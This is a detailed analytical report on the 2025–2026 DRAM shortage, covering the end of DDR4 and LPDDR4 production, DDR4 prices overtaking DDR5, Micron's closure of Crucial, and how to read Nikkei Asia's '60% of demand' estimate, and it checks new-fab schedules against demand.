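Their plans differed by company and product, and several changed later. In the table, the dates for DDR3 and Samsung's original DDR4 plan come from Tom's Hardware, and Samsung's DDR4 extension comes from SemiMedia's *Samsung delays DDR4 1z phase-out to 2026 amid surging demand* (2025). Samsung's LPDDR4 dates come from SamMobile (2026), and Micron's dates come from its own remarks in June 2025. The SK Hynix DDR4 entry comes from *Samsung and SK Hynix Extend DDR4 Lifecycles*, a blog post by Microchip USA, which sells scarce chips.

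| Maker | DDR3 | DDR4 | LPDDR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Reportedly ended in 2024 | Last orders planned for June 2025 and deliveries for December 2025; later extended to the end of 2026 | Last orders taken by April 2026; production until the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Reportedly ended in 2024 | Reportedly extended | – |
| Micron | – | Last shipments to high-volume customers between about December 2025 and March 2026; several more years for some industries | Same as DDR4 |

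Some press reports gave an earlier end date for Micron's parts. TrendForce relayed a report that Micron sent its notices in June 2025 and would stop shipping DDR4 within two to three months. Micron said that month that it had sent notices "several months ago" and would make final shipments in two to three quarters. Micron's statement is the better source, and the difference matters to buyers building a last stock of parts.

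Samsung extended DDR4 production partly because of its difficulties with HBM. In August 2025, it was behind SK Hynix and Micron in passing the certification tests that customers require before using HBM chips. In the meantime, Samsung could profitably make DDR4 on an older process, known as 1z. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to delay its planned DDR4 end-of-life* also cites a long-term contract that barred a major customer from cancelling or returning goods. The extra DDR4 was for servers, so it would do little for people buying memory for a home computer.

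By contrast, in May 2026 Samsung's website listed both LPDDR4 and its faster variant, LPDDR4X, as discontinued (SamMobile, 2026). SamMobile expected Samsung to use the production lines for newer types such as LPDDR5.

### Why the makers convert old lines

Makers convert old lines mainly for the extra bits that a newer node provides. Micron made its DDR4 and LPDDR4 mainly on 1-alpha, two nodes behind 1-gamma. The second step alone fits 30% more bits into the same area. If a company converted 10 out of 100 wafers and got 30% more bits from each, total output would rise by 3%. Reusing a building is also much quicker than constructing one, although output dips at first.

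Micron reserves its newest nodes for DDR5, LPDDR5 and HBM, so when it converts a 1-alpha line to a newer node, that line stops producing DDR4. Total DRAM supply can then rise while DDR4 supply falls, which helps only buyers whose products can use the newer types.

Many owners of older PCs and servers can't install DDR5, because DDR4 and DDR5 modules have different connectors and voltages, and a processor has to support the type of memory installed. They must keep buying DDR4 or replace much of the machine. Some have chosen to keep the machine, and others have gone back to DDR4 because DDR5 became so expensive. Ganti (2026) reported in *Samsung to shutter LPDDR4 memory production by the end of 2026* that AMD kept AM4, its DDR4-based processor platform, on sale and planned to relaunch a popular processor for it. Samsung itself still used LPDDR4 in many of its cheaper phones.

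Cars, industrial machines, defence equipment and network hardware are harder to change. Their makers often sell one design for many years and would have to redesign and retest it for a new type of memory. Micron promised to keep supplying these customers with chips from its 1-alpha lines for several years, but in relatively small volumes. That protects a car company with a supply agreement much more than a small manufacturer that buys through distributors.

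### DDR4 becomes more expensive than DDR5

The makers' notices caused a shortage of DDR4, which had been cheap and in decline. By June 2025, Micron was rationing DDR4 and expected shortages of LPDDR4 to increase. It was also raising prices for industrial buyers because supplies were limited and distributors held little stock. DDR4 brought in only a low single-digit percentage of Micron's revenue, so the shortage mattered far more to its customers than to the company.

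Some expected the price rise to pass quickly. On its earnings call of 24 July 2025, SK Hynix attributed it to a short-term surge in demand from customers worried about supply. Analysts cited by TrendForce pointed to the change from DDR2 to DDR3, when the older memory cost more than the newer for about four months before prices returned to normal. Demand would fall once buyers stocking up on DDR4 had enough.

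Prices instead kept rising for more than a year. The benchmark price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached $27.50 in October 2026, up 5.8% from September and more than double the price a year earlier. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, counted this as the nineteenth monthly record in a row. A run of that length would have begun in April 2025, when news came out that Samsung planned to stop making DDR4. The timing fits the idea that Samsung's withdrawal set off the rise, but the withdrawal can't explain the whole increase, because DDR5 prices also soared.

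DDR4 now costs more than DDR5, its replacement. The October increase implies that DDR4 cost about $26 in September, or $3.25 a gigabit. The contract price of DDR5 that month was $3 a gigabit, so DDR4 was about 8% more expensive. TechRadar also cited Barclays figures showing that contract prices rose 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5 over three months.

Even so, a wafer of DDR5 probably earns more than a wafer of DDR4. If a newer process gets 30% more bits from each wafer, DDR5 at $3 a gigabit brings in about 20% more revenue per wafer than DDR4 at $3.25. This may be why Samsung delayed a shutdown because of high prices, but the large makers haven't built new DDR4 lines. A new line would also be worthwhile only if a buyer promised several years of orders, and the products that use DDR4 are ageing.

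When Samsung delayed the DDR4 shutdown in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported a record spot price of $60 for a "16GB" module. This was almost certainly the price of a single 16-gigabit chip, or $3.75 a gigabit. A 16-gigabyte module holds eight times as much, 128 gigabits, so at $60 it would cost only 47 cents a gigabit. That is less than half the 2018 peak for server modules, which Counterpoint puts at about $1.

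### Micron closes Crucial

On 3 December 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it would close Crucial, the 29-year-old brand under which it sold memory modules and solid-state drives to consumers through shops, websites and distributors. Crucial shipments would continue until the end of February 2026, and Micron would honour warranties after that. It would keep selling Micron-branded enterprise products to commercial customers.

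Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, attributed the decision to a surge in demand caused by the growth of AI data centres. He said Micron wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Crucial's customers were mostly people upgrading or building their own computers, along with small businesses.

The closure freed chips that would have gone into Crucial modules for Micron's other customers, without reducing the amount of DRAM that Micron could make. The announcement did not include Crucial's sales or the number of bits involved, so it is impossible to calculate how much memory data centres gained. The loss to shoppers was larger than Crucial's share of the retail market would suggest, because Crucial had its own source of chips, while independent module makers soon faced shortages.

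Micron's decision to give up retail sales was unusual because memory prices were rising steeply, and it could have made good money from retail customers in 2026. But those customers buy a few modules at a time with no commitment to buy more, whereas a cloud company may order for several years. The decision suggests that Micron expected the large accounts to be worth more over the long run than the retail profits it was giving up.

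### How much Nanya, Winbond and CXMT replaced

As the large makers withdrew, most Taiwanese suppliers of older memory increased their revenue by more than 30% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue* (2026). Growth was even faster in the third quarter of 2026. 박 reported the TrendForce figures below. PSMC's figure covers only its own DRAM, not the chips it makes to other companies' designs.

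| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nanya | $4.18 billion | 59.9% |
| Winbond | $1.49 billion | 48.9% |
| PSMC | $0.2 billion | 74.2% |

Together the three Taiwanese companies earned about $5.9 billion, up from $3.7 billion in the previous quarter. The whole DRAM market grew by 24.5% over the same period, so they gained market share, but they still accounted for only about 3% of DRAM revenue.

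The companies' revenue grew faster than the amount of memory they supplied, because prices were rising quickly. A rise of about 25% in DDR4 prices would account for a large part of Nanya's revenue growth. The rest could have come from selling more bits, shifting to more expensive products, or replacing old contracts with new ones at current prices. TrendForce's revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

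The gap was also large compared with the companies trying to fill it. Micron expected revenue of about $20 billion in the second half of its 2025 financial year, so a low single-digit percentage means DDR4 brought in perhaps $100 million to $300 million a quarter. Nanya's total DRAM revenue was only a few hundred million dollars in the third quarter of 2025, judging by its 1% share of a market of about $39 billion. Nanya would have had to expand substantially to replace Micron's DDR4 alone, and Samsung and SK Hynix were planning to withdraw as well.

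CXMT is much larger and could do more. LaPedus reports in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that its share of DRAM revenue rose from 3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Ganti cited a Korean report that CXMT was working with GigaDevice, a Chinese chip company without its own factories, to supply LPDDR4X, DDR4 and DDR3 to customers who still needed them. This may be the most practical alternative for makers of cheap phones as Samsung discontinues LPDDR4.

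CXMT's growing share doesn't show how much older memory it supplies, though, because it also makes DDR5 and LPDDR5 and has the same incentive as its rivals to use new capacity for them. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under further pressure as the large makers begin to ship HBM4, which is more expensive, but a decline for that reason would not mean that CXMT was producing less.

Prices are a better guide to whether buyers could find enough DDR4. In autumn 2026, DDR4 prices were still rising faster than DDR5 prices. That should have stopped if the smaller makers had replaced most of the supply that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron withdrew, so the replacement supply had probably fallen well short of demand.

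## April 2026: what Nikkei Asia reported and what the 60% can mean

Nikkei Asia published "Memory shortage set to run until 2027 as chipmakers focus on AI" on 18 April 2026, a month after Chey Tae-won's warning about 2030. Other outlets reported on the article within days. The account below relies on their reports, which quote only a few sentences from the original.

### The article's claims and their sources

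The fullest retelling of Nikkei Asia's report is in the Czech technical weekly Technický týdeník. Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*, and iClarified's *Global Memory Shortage to Hit Smartphones and Macs Until 2027* (2026) add details. Wccftech quotes the most important sentence, in which Nikkei Asia predicted a shortage until around 2027 and said the leading American and Korean makers were expanding DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand".

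The table lists the article's main claims and the source for each, where a retelling names one.

| Claim | Source named |
|---|---|
| The largest makers are raising DRAM production at a pace that will meet about 60% of demand | None |
| Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have about 90% of the DRAM market | None |
| Production must grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to end the shortage, and current plans amount to 7.5% | Counterpoint |
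| Supply and demand will not return to normal until 2028 | MS Hwang of Counterpoint |
| Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 | Unnamed analysts |
| Smartphone sales will fall 13% in 2026 | IDC, a market research firm |
| Memory will make up nearly 40% of the cost of making a cheap phone by mid-2026, up from about 20% | Unclear |
| Turmoil in the Middle East is raising the cost of electricity and materials | None |
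| Shortages of memory for AI could last until 2030 | Chey Tae-won of SK Group |

Nikkei Asia attributed the slow pace mainly to the time it takes to build factories. Only SK Hynix's new line at Cheongju would add supply in 2026, and most other plants would contribute in 2027 or later. The three large makers were also prioritizing HBM, so buyers of phone and PC memory could expect less from the new plants than AI companies could.

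The 60% figure that made the headlines has no named source, so it can't safely be called a Counterpoint estimate. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, attributed it to Nikkei itself and only the growth rates to Counterpoint. Hwang did not repeat the figure when he spoke to Benzinga in August. In Benzinga's *The Memory Bottleneck Is Set To Persist Until 2028, Expert Says* (2026), he again named 2028, this time as the earliest year in which all the makers' expansion plans would add to output together.

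### Where the retellings disagree

Retellings disagree most about what kind of memory the 60% covers. Maruccia applied it to HBM alone and credited it to analysts. The sentence Wccftech quotes refers to DRAM production in general, and no other retelling limits the figure to HBM, so the HBM-only reading is almost certainly a mistake.

The outlets also dated the figure differently. Chee and several others expected supply to reach 60% of demand by the end of 2027. Hi-Tech.ua's *DRAM shortage set to last through the end of the decade* applied the figure to current manufacturing capacity, and *RAM Shortage Expected to Continue Into Next Year or Later* described a 40% gap between supply and demand "in the meantime". In the quoted sentence, "until around 2027" refers to how long the shortage will last, and the 60% has no date.

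There are smaller differences in the growth rates:

- 80 Level's *Analysts Say Global RAM Shortage Will Extend Into Next Year* gave 7.5% as the industry's current growth, while Chee and Technický týdeník described it as what current plans would deliver.
- The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Supply Expected to Meet Only 60% of Demand Through Next Year* reported a need for "more than 12%" and growth "in the 7% range", and attributed the estimate of what was needed to the market in general.
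- iClarified and Wallstreetcn's *Memory Crisis Deepens* (2026) applied the 12% to capacity. Most others applied it to production or output.
- Chee's wording, growth of 12% "through to 2027", could mean a single rise over the whole period. Technický týdeník and Digital Today both made it 12% a year.

*RAM Shortage Expected to Continue Into Next Year or Later* is wrong to say that Cheongju would remain the only major source of HBM for the rest of 2026, because Samsung and Micron supplied half of the market by revenue in the second quarter. Technický týdeník more plausibly reports that SK Hynix was the only one of the three makers whose new capacity would help supply in 2026.

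The number of outlets repeating "60% by the end of 2027" is poor evidence for the claim, because many of them worked from one another. A dozen headlines may come from one or two readings of a single sentence. Wccftech and Hi-Tech.ua both credited The Verge, and Digital Today relied on the Japanese site Gigazine. Wallstreetcn and the Vietnamese site Index.vn gave the same examples as Wccftech: the end of DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4, the closure of Crucial, and the move to HBM and SOCAMM2, a type of server memory module.

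### What growth of 12% and 7.5% would do to supply

Counterpoint's two rates are enough to calculate a supply-demand ratio for 2027. Call the industry's output in 2025 S. If growth of 12% a year ends the shortage in 2027, demand in that year must equal the output the industry would then reach:

demand in 2027 = S × 1.12² = 1.254 S

planned supply in 2027 = S × 1.075² = 1.156 S

supply ÷ demand = 1.156 ÷ 1.254 = 92%

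The shortfall is about 8% of demand. This doesn't depend on how short the market already was in 2025, because the 12% covers both the existing shortage and the growth in demand. If 12% and 7.5% were total increases over the two years, as Chee's wording allows, supply would meet 96% of demand.

If planned supply of 1.156 S met only 60% of demand in 2027, demand would be 1.926 S, nearly double 2025 output. Makers would have to increase output by about 39% a year to meet that demand. Growth of 12% a year would raise the share of demand met only from 60% to 65%, so the shortage would continue.

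Hi-Tech.ua's version, in which supply already met only 60% of demand in April 2026, is no easier to reconcile with Counterpoint's rates. Two years of 12% annual growth would raise supply from 60% to 75% of April 2026 demand, so demand would have to fall by a quarter for the shortage to end.

The difference between 92% and 60% is too large to come from rounding, so either the 60% measures something other than supply as a share of total demand, or Nikkei Asia combined two estimates that define demand very differently.

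### Counterpoint's rates probably count wafers

A growth rate of 7.5% would be remarkably low for DRAM bits. On 18 March 2026, a month before the article, Micron forecast that the industry's DRAM bits would grow by a low-20s percentage that year (MarketBeat, 2026). On a later call, Micron raised the forecast to the low to mid 20s and expected its own DRAM supply to grow at about the same rate, as Dolphin Research noted.

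Growth in wafers is usually much slower. The research firm DRAMeXchange forecast that DRAM supply would rise by 19.6% in 2018, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight*, while the three large makers planned to start only 5% to 7% more wafers. The rest of the growth had to come from getting 12% to 14% more bits out of each wafer (1.196 divided by 1.07 and by 1.05).

The figures for 2026 fit the same pattern if Counterpoint's 7.5% refers to growth in wafers. If we take Micron's "low 20s" as 22%, bits per wafer would rise by 13.5% (1.22 ÷ 1.075 = 1.135). The 7.5% is also close to the 8.7% growth in wafer capacity that analysts had expected for 2025.

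Counterpoint may have counted bits, but only for some products or companies. Conventional DRAM could grow more slowly than the total if HBM took most of the new wafers. Limiting the count to the three large makers is a weaker explanation, because Micron expected to keep pace with the industry and the three produce most of the world's DRAM. If they made 90% of all bits and grew by 7.5%, the other makers would have to expand by about 150% in a year to bring the industry's growth up to 22%.

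The 92% is the same whether output is counted in wafers or bits, provided that bits per wafer rise equally fast on both paths, because the improvement cancels out in the division. The growth rates, however, are much higher in bits. If 12% more wafers each held 13.5% more bits, the industry would need about 27% more bits a year to end the shortage, but it was likely to produce only 22% more.

### If the 60% is a share of total demand

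On a plain reading, the quoted sentence means that DRAM makers would produce 60 units of memory for every 100 the world's buyers need, a shortfall of 40%. Most of the retellings understood it this way.

No other estimate for the whole market came close to that. For 2026, Gartner projected an undersupply of 6.3%, and TrendForce later put the shortfall at 1% to 2%. In PhoneArena's *Think the memory crunch isn't affecting you?*, Lisa Lee, chief executive of the research firm SigmaIntel, expected a shortage of 5% to 6% in both DRAM and NAND, with DRAM easing more than NAND the following year. Even Chey, the most pessimistic of the forecasters, put the wafer shortfall at more than 20% of demand, according to 3DTested's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*.

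These estimates mostly describe 2026, and the 60% could describe the end of 2027. But if bit output grew by 22% in 2027, demand would have to grow by about 90% for the share of demand met to fall from Gartner's 94% to 60% in one year.

Hwang's date for the end of the shortage, 2028, is also hard to reconcile with a 40% gap. If supply met 60% of demand in 2027, it would have to rise by 67% in 2028 to catch up, even if demand stopped growing. If it met 92%, it would have to rise by about 9% with flat demand, or 22% if demand kept growing by 12% a year. Making 22% more wafers in a year would still be very ambitious, but several new plants were due to be operating by then.

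The 60% figure could still be right under a broader definition of demand that included purchases prevented by high prices, such as memory for the phones that IDC expected to go unsold. Nikkei Asia's 60% might refer to demand at the old prices, and Counterpoint's 12% to demand at current prices.

High prices would have to eliminate 35% of 2027 demand, though, since demand would be 1.926 S on the broad measure and 1.254 S on the narrow one. Gartner expected the shortage to remove only 7% of phone and PC demand in 2026, and the large cloud companies were still buying at almost any price. None of the retellings mentions a calculation of demand at the old prices.

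### If the 60% is a fill rate

A 60% fill rate would mean that customers received 60% of the memory they asked for. That figure is believable given other reports. Before Nikkei Asia's article, PC Gamer reported that Samsung could fill only 70% of its DRAM orders, and by late November the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary put customers' fill rate at about 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*.

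The 60% could be a fill rate, but the wording fits that reading less well, and there is no direct evidence that Nikkei Asia meant it. Nikkei Asia compared demand with how fast makers were raising production, and none of the retellings mentions orders, requests or deliveries in connection with the 60%.

Even if it did, the world could still have more than 60% of the memory it needs, because buyers in a shortage have good reason to ask several suppliers for the same memory.

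Suppose a server company needs 90 units a quarter and normally buys 30 from each of the three large makers. It expects all three to cut its allocation, so it orders 50 from each. Each delivers 27, so the company receives 81 units, or 90% of what it needs. But each maker records a fill rate of 54%, and demand measured by adding up their order books is 150 units.

DRAM makers can't easily detect duplicate requests. A request for 50 units looks the same to Samsung whether the customer's business is growing or the customer has sent the same request to Micron.

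Fill rates can also keep falling after a shortage has stopped getting worse, because buyers inflate their orders to offset the previous quarter's fill rate. Suppose buyers need 90 units in total and makers can deliver 81. Buyers first request 90 and receive 90% of that, so next quarter they divide their need by 0.9 and request 100. They again receive 81, which is now a fill rate of 81%, so they raise their next request further.

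| Quarter | Units requested | Units delivered | Fill rate | Share of real need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 81 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 111 | 81 | 73% | 90% |
| 4 | 123 | 81 | 66% | 90% |
| 5 | 137 | 81 | 59% | 90% |

In this invented market, the fill rate in quarter *n* is 0.9 to the power *n*. It drops below 60% within five quarters, even though production and the real need for memory stay the same. Real buyers are less uniform, and some can't risk receiving everything they order. But the example shows that a fill rate near 60% can occur alongside a supply-demand ratio above 90%.

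Buyers behaved in ways that inflate requests, according to good evidence, but there is less evidence that they ordered the same memory twice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried the Reuters report that large Chinese companies were lobbying both Samsung and SK Hynix for supplies. Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil* described PC makers and electronics suppliers steadily arriving at SK Hynix's headquarters for urgent meetings from October 2025. But a company that visits two suppliers may be splitting one order between them rather than placing it twice.

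On 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after Nikkei Asia's article, Samsung reported record-low fulfilment rates as customers rushed to secure future supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*. Some of those customers were presumably requesting memory before they needed it. Early requests lower the current fulfilment rate just as duplicate ones do, even if the customer eventually uses every chip.

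Makers have some protection against inflated requests. In December 2025, according to MarketBeat, Micron was discussing multi-year contracts with "specific commitments" from customers. A customer that has to pay for everything it orders is much less likely to place duplicate orders. A fill rate based on binding contracts would therefore be a better guide to real need than one based on requests, but the published rates don't separate the two.

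The risk of duplicate orders also gives makers a reason to expand cautiously. If supply improves, a buyer who has ordered the same memory three times can cancel two of the orders, and demand that looked certain disappears within weeks. Samsung told investors that it would balance investment against demand and prices to "minimize the risk of oversupply", PC Gamer reported. Samsung also had a commercial interest in keeping supply tight, so caution about duplicate orders is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

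Fill rates can also understate need. A small phone maker that can't afford memory at current prices may stop asking for it, which raises the fill rate without anyone receiving more.

### If the 60% is a share of the increase needed

Counterpoint's figure for planned growth is 62.5% of the growth needed (7.5 ÷ 12). Compounded over two years, planned growth is 15.6% and needed growth is 25.4%, a ratio of 61%. A reporter could reasonably round either result to "about 60%".

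On this reading, the makers were planning about 60% of the *additional* production needed to end the shortage. Suppose the industry made 100 units of DRAM in 2025. It would need to make 125.4 in 2027 but would make 115.6. The 9.9-unit shortfall is 39% of the increase needed but 8% of demand.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no retelling confirms it. Digital Today came closest by pairing the 60% with the statement that output would need to rise 12% a year to meet 100% of demand, but it still described the 60% as a share of demand. Index.vn noted that 7.5% is less than two-thirds of 12% but presented this as a separate fact from the 60%.

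The wording offers some support for reading "demand" as the additional memory buyers will need. Nikkei Asia wrote about suppliers raising production "at a pace", which suggests a comparison between growth rates. iClarified and Technický týdeník both described the *planned increase* in output as covering about 60% of demand. That makes sense if they meant additional demand, but an increase of 15.6% over two years couldn't supply 60% of the whole market.

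The main objection is that the quoted sentence has no such qualification. "Meet only about 60% of demand" normally refers to all demand, and reporters at a business newspaper should know the difference. The match could also be a coincidence, because "about 60%" covers anything from perhaps 57% to 63%.

Even so, the 60% was most likely calculated as a share of the increase needed. That share follows from two numbers in the same article, and this reading fits Hwang's date of 2028 and avoids a 40% shortfall that no other market-wide estimate supports. Reading the 60% as a share of total demand fits the sentence better but contradicts Counterpoint's rates. A 60% fill rate could be consistent with those rates, but nothing in the sentence suggests one.

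This reading also has a weakness if the growth rates are for wafers. With the same 13.5% yearly gain in bits per wafer, planned bit output would rise by 49% over two years, but it would need to rise by 62% to meet demand. The makers would be planning about 60% of the extra wafers needed but almost 80% of the extra memory. Total supply in 2027 would be 92% of demand in either case.

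## New factories: the plans of April 2026 and their progress by December

By December 2026, most of the plants the three large makers were planning in April were on time or ahead of schedule. But few of these plants could add much memory before 2028, and most of the growth in 2026 came from the makers' existing buildings.

### From building site to finished memory

Construction takes the longest. Micron broke ground on a new cleanroom at Hiroshima in July 2026 and plans to start moving equipment in during the second half of 2028, at least two years later. SemiVision Research pointed out in *The AI Boom Has a Memory Problem* that environmental reviews and site preparation come before construction.

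A fab also needs large supplies of power and water and somewhere to treat its waste. By early November, builders had finished the frame of the first half of SK Hynix's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. The wastewater plant and underground water tank were more than 99% complete, and the building that houses the central utilities was about 90% complete. The first half as a whole was 85.58% complete, with interior finishing and electrical work still to do.

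Once a cleanroom is ready, the maker installs its machines, connects them to gas, chemicals and power, and adjusts them until they work together. heise's *More memory* estimated that this stage takes at least six months, after which series production can begin. Each wafer then spends several months in the fab, and the finished parts still have to reach customers. A plant that starts up at the end of 2026 will therefore add little to supply before the end of 2027.

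Large customers also test chips from a new line before accepting them, because the same design can behave differently when made on different machines. Approval can delay sales for a long time even when the maker already knows how to make the chips, as Samsung's trouble getting its HBM approved in 2025 showed. Yield is usually low at first, so even an approved line may need months to reach its planned output.

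A new fab has at least three important dates:

- It opens when the first cleanroom is ready for equipment.
- Its first wafers come out when the first machines begin production.
- It reaches full production when all the planned machines are running at normal yields, which can take years because makers fill a large building in stages.

News reports often treat a factory's opening, pilot production and first production shipments as the same milestone. For Yongin, Financial News' *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron race to secure cleanrooms* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for starting operations, while heise mentioned pilot production in February or March. 이 acknowledged the confusion and wrote that SK Hynix will open the first cleanroom in February 2027 and ship its first production wafers in the fourth quarter. SK Hynix had brought the opening forward by three months, from May to February, although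 comparing May with the fourth quarter would suggest a delay of about six months.

Capacity figures can be just as misleading, because cleanroom space may stay empty for years. Korea JoongAng Daily's March overview of Korean fabs, reposted on SemiWiki (2026), described six cleanrooms in the first Yongin fab. The first three would start operating in 2027, with room for 150,000 wafers a month, and the other three would add another 150,000. In July, however, *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026) cited a report that the first set of machines would handle only about 20,000 wafers a month.

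The full Yongin fab's capacity would equal 13% of the industry's estimated 2025 capacity of 2.25 million wafers a month, and the first set of machines would provide less than 1%. Even if those machines ran at full speed throughout the fourth quarter of 2027, they would process 60,000 wafers, about 0.2% of the industry's annual capacity.

### The main projects

The table compares the plans as of April 2026 with later information. The earlier dates for Samsung and SK Hynix come from heise, Financial News and SemiWiki. Micron's earlier dates come from MarketBeat for Idaho, Micron itself for Singapore, Financial News for Tongluo, and reports on Nikkei Asia's article for Hiroshima. The later Hiroshima date comes from Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). The July entry for Samsung's fifth fab comes from Yu's *Samsung preps multi-billion-dollar P5 orders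 as AI boom speeds up memory demand* (2026).

| Project | Plan by April 2026 | Later information | Planned wafers a month | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, fourth Pyeongtaek fab (P4) | Complete in Q4 2026 | – | 100,000–120,000 | DDR5 and HBM |
| Samsung, fifth Pyeongtaek fab (P5) | Complete in first half of 2027; mass production at end of 2027 or in late 2028 | Preparing equipment orders in July 2026 | – | HBM, other DRAM, NAND and possibly chips for other companies |
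| SK Hynix, M15X at Cheongju | First cleanroom operating in February 2026; second open in March | – | Up to 70,000 more during 2026 | Mainly HBM |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin fab (Y1) | Complete in February 2027; equipment from Q2 2027 | First cleanroom in February 2027; first production wafers in Q4 2027 | 20,000 at first; room for 300,000 | Advanced DRAM |
| Micron, first new Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 | – | – | DRAM, including HBM |
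| Micron, Singapore | Adding to HBM supply from 2027 | – | None | HBM assembly and testing |
| Micron, Tongluo | Shipments from second half of 2027 | – | – | DRAM, including HBM |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Mass production in 2028 | Equipment from second half of 2028 | – | DRAM, including HBM |

Samsung's P4 should be the largest source of new wafers in 2027. Samsung processed almost 7.5 million wafers in 2024 and expected to process more than 8 million in 2026, according to heise, which cited the research firm Omdia. Running P4 at 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month would add 15% to 18% to that. But the increase in memory could be much smaller. DIGITIMES's *Samsung's P4 HBM push could worsen DRAM crunch in 2027* reported that Samsung would give much of the P4 cleanroom to HBM. At a trade ratio of three, 120,000 HBM wafers hold only as much memory as 40,000 DDR5 wafers.

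SemiWiki also gives a figure for Samsung of more than 200,000 wafers a month on its 1c process by the end of 2026. 1c is Samsung's newest process in production and roughly the counterpart of Micron's 1-gamma. The figure includes lines that Samsung was converting from older processes, so it measures how much of Samsung's production would use 1c. Adding it to the planned capacity of P4 would count many of the same wafers twice.

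The two mass-production dates for P5 are up to a year apart. Financial News reported in February that Samsung had moved its target from early 2028 to the end of 2027. Two weeks later, SemiWiki gave the latter part of 2028, although it also described a schedule about six months faster than before. Both could be right if the earlier date refers to first wafers and the later one to high-volume production. Yongin will need eight to ten months between opening a cleanroom and producing its first wafers there. At that pace, if Samsung finishes P5 between January and June 2027, it would produce its first wafers between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. On either schedule, P5 will add little to supply before 2028.

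SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju reached a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month in 2025. The extra 70,000 a month planned for 2026 is about 3% of world capacity. But SK Hynix is using the fab mainly for HBM, and at a trade ratio of three, those wafers hold only as much memory as 23,000 wafers of DDR5, or roughly 1% of world capacity. M15X will therefore help AI companies that need HBM much more than PC makers that need DDR5.

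Micron's four projects have similar dates, but not all of them would add much DRAM output. In its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in September 2025, Micron said it expected the first wafers from Idaho "in 2027", and by December it had narrowed this to the middle of the year. A second Idaho fab would add capacity beyond 2028. The Singapore project is a plant for assembling and testing HBM. It can help Micron turn more of its chips into finished stacks, but it can't process more wafers, so it adds almost nothing to total DRAM output.

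Tongluo, in Taiwan, shows how much time an existing building can save. Micron bought the plant from PSMC (Powerchip) for about $2 billion, Financial News reported. It already has a cleanroom for 300-millimetre wafers, which should let Micron start mass production more than a year sooner than in a new building. Micron still has to install and tune its own equipment there, and it plans to increase shipments from the second half of 2027. (Powerchip's name for this plant is also P5, but it has no connection with Samsung's fifth fab.)

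### Whether Hiroshima has slipped

In April, reports on Nikkei Asia's article said mass production at Micron's Hiroshima factory would start in 2028. According to EconoTimes, the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary told reporters in late November that the company would install equipment in the second half of 2028 and then expand capacity in stages. Taken alone, these statements suggest a delay of several months.

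The November date was not new, because Micron had already given the second half of 2028 as the date for equipment when it broke ground in Hiroshima in July. That same week, 권 (2026), in *마이크론, 日 히로시마에 14조 투자…차세대 D램·HBM 생산기지 구축*, reported a 2028 target for shipping products. 每日经济新闻's *美光在日本广岛的晶圆厂扩建动工，投资约93亿美元布局HBM产能* (2026) gave summer 2028 as the expected start of shipments.

Micron can't ship chips from its Hiroshima factory in summer 2028 if the machines only begin to arrive in the second half of that year. SK Hynix expects to need about six months at Yongin from the start of installation to the first production wafers. On a similar schedule, Hiroshima would produce its first wafers in the first half of 2029. Micron might ship some chips in late 2028 if the machines arrive in July and everything goes well, but substantial output that year is very unlikely.

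The equipment date therefore didn't slip between July and November. It may have slipped between April and July, but an earlier confusion of the equipment date with the production date would also explain the difference. Micron's announcement is better evidence than press reports of a shipping target, so 2029 is the safer estimate for when useful supply will arrive.

Micron's Hiroshima project is its largest expansion there since it acquired the Japanese memory maker Elpida in 2013. The first stage covers about 300,000 square feet, and press reports put the total investment at 1.5 trillion yen. Japan's government has offered up to 536 billion yen in support. The expansion will not add to DRAM supply by the end of 2027, when the period covered by Nikkei Asia's estimate ends.

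### Ahead of schedule but too late for buyers

By spring 2026 most of these factories' schedules were being moved earlier, though articles about the shortage sometimes call the factories delayed and Samsung did postpone P5 during the slump. heise reported that Samsung had moved the completion of P4 from the first quarter of 2027 to the fourth quarter of 2026. SK Hynix moved the opening of Yongin from May to February 2027 and that of the second cleanroom at M15X from April to March 2026. The February date for Yongin has held. SemiWiki reported it in March, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) in June, and 이 in November.

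The factories are on schedule but late relative to demand. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June the company cut 12 years from the timetable for the whole Yongin site, where it plans four fabs, but warned that even this would not be enough for the AI memory demand it expected. At the end of September, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said he could not see when supply and demand would balance, even with the industry's planned cleanrooms, as 鲍 reported in *美光电话会*. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, but they are also spending heavily on the assumption that demand will last.

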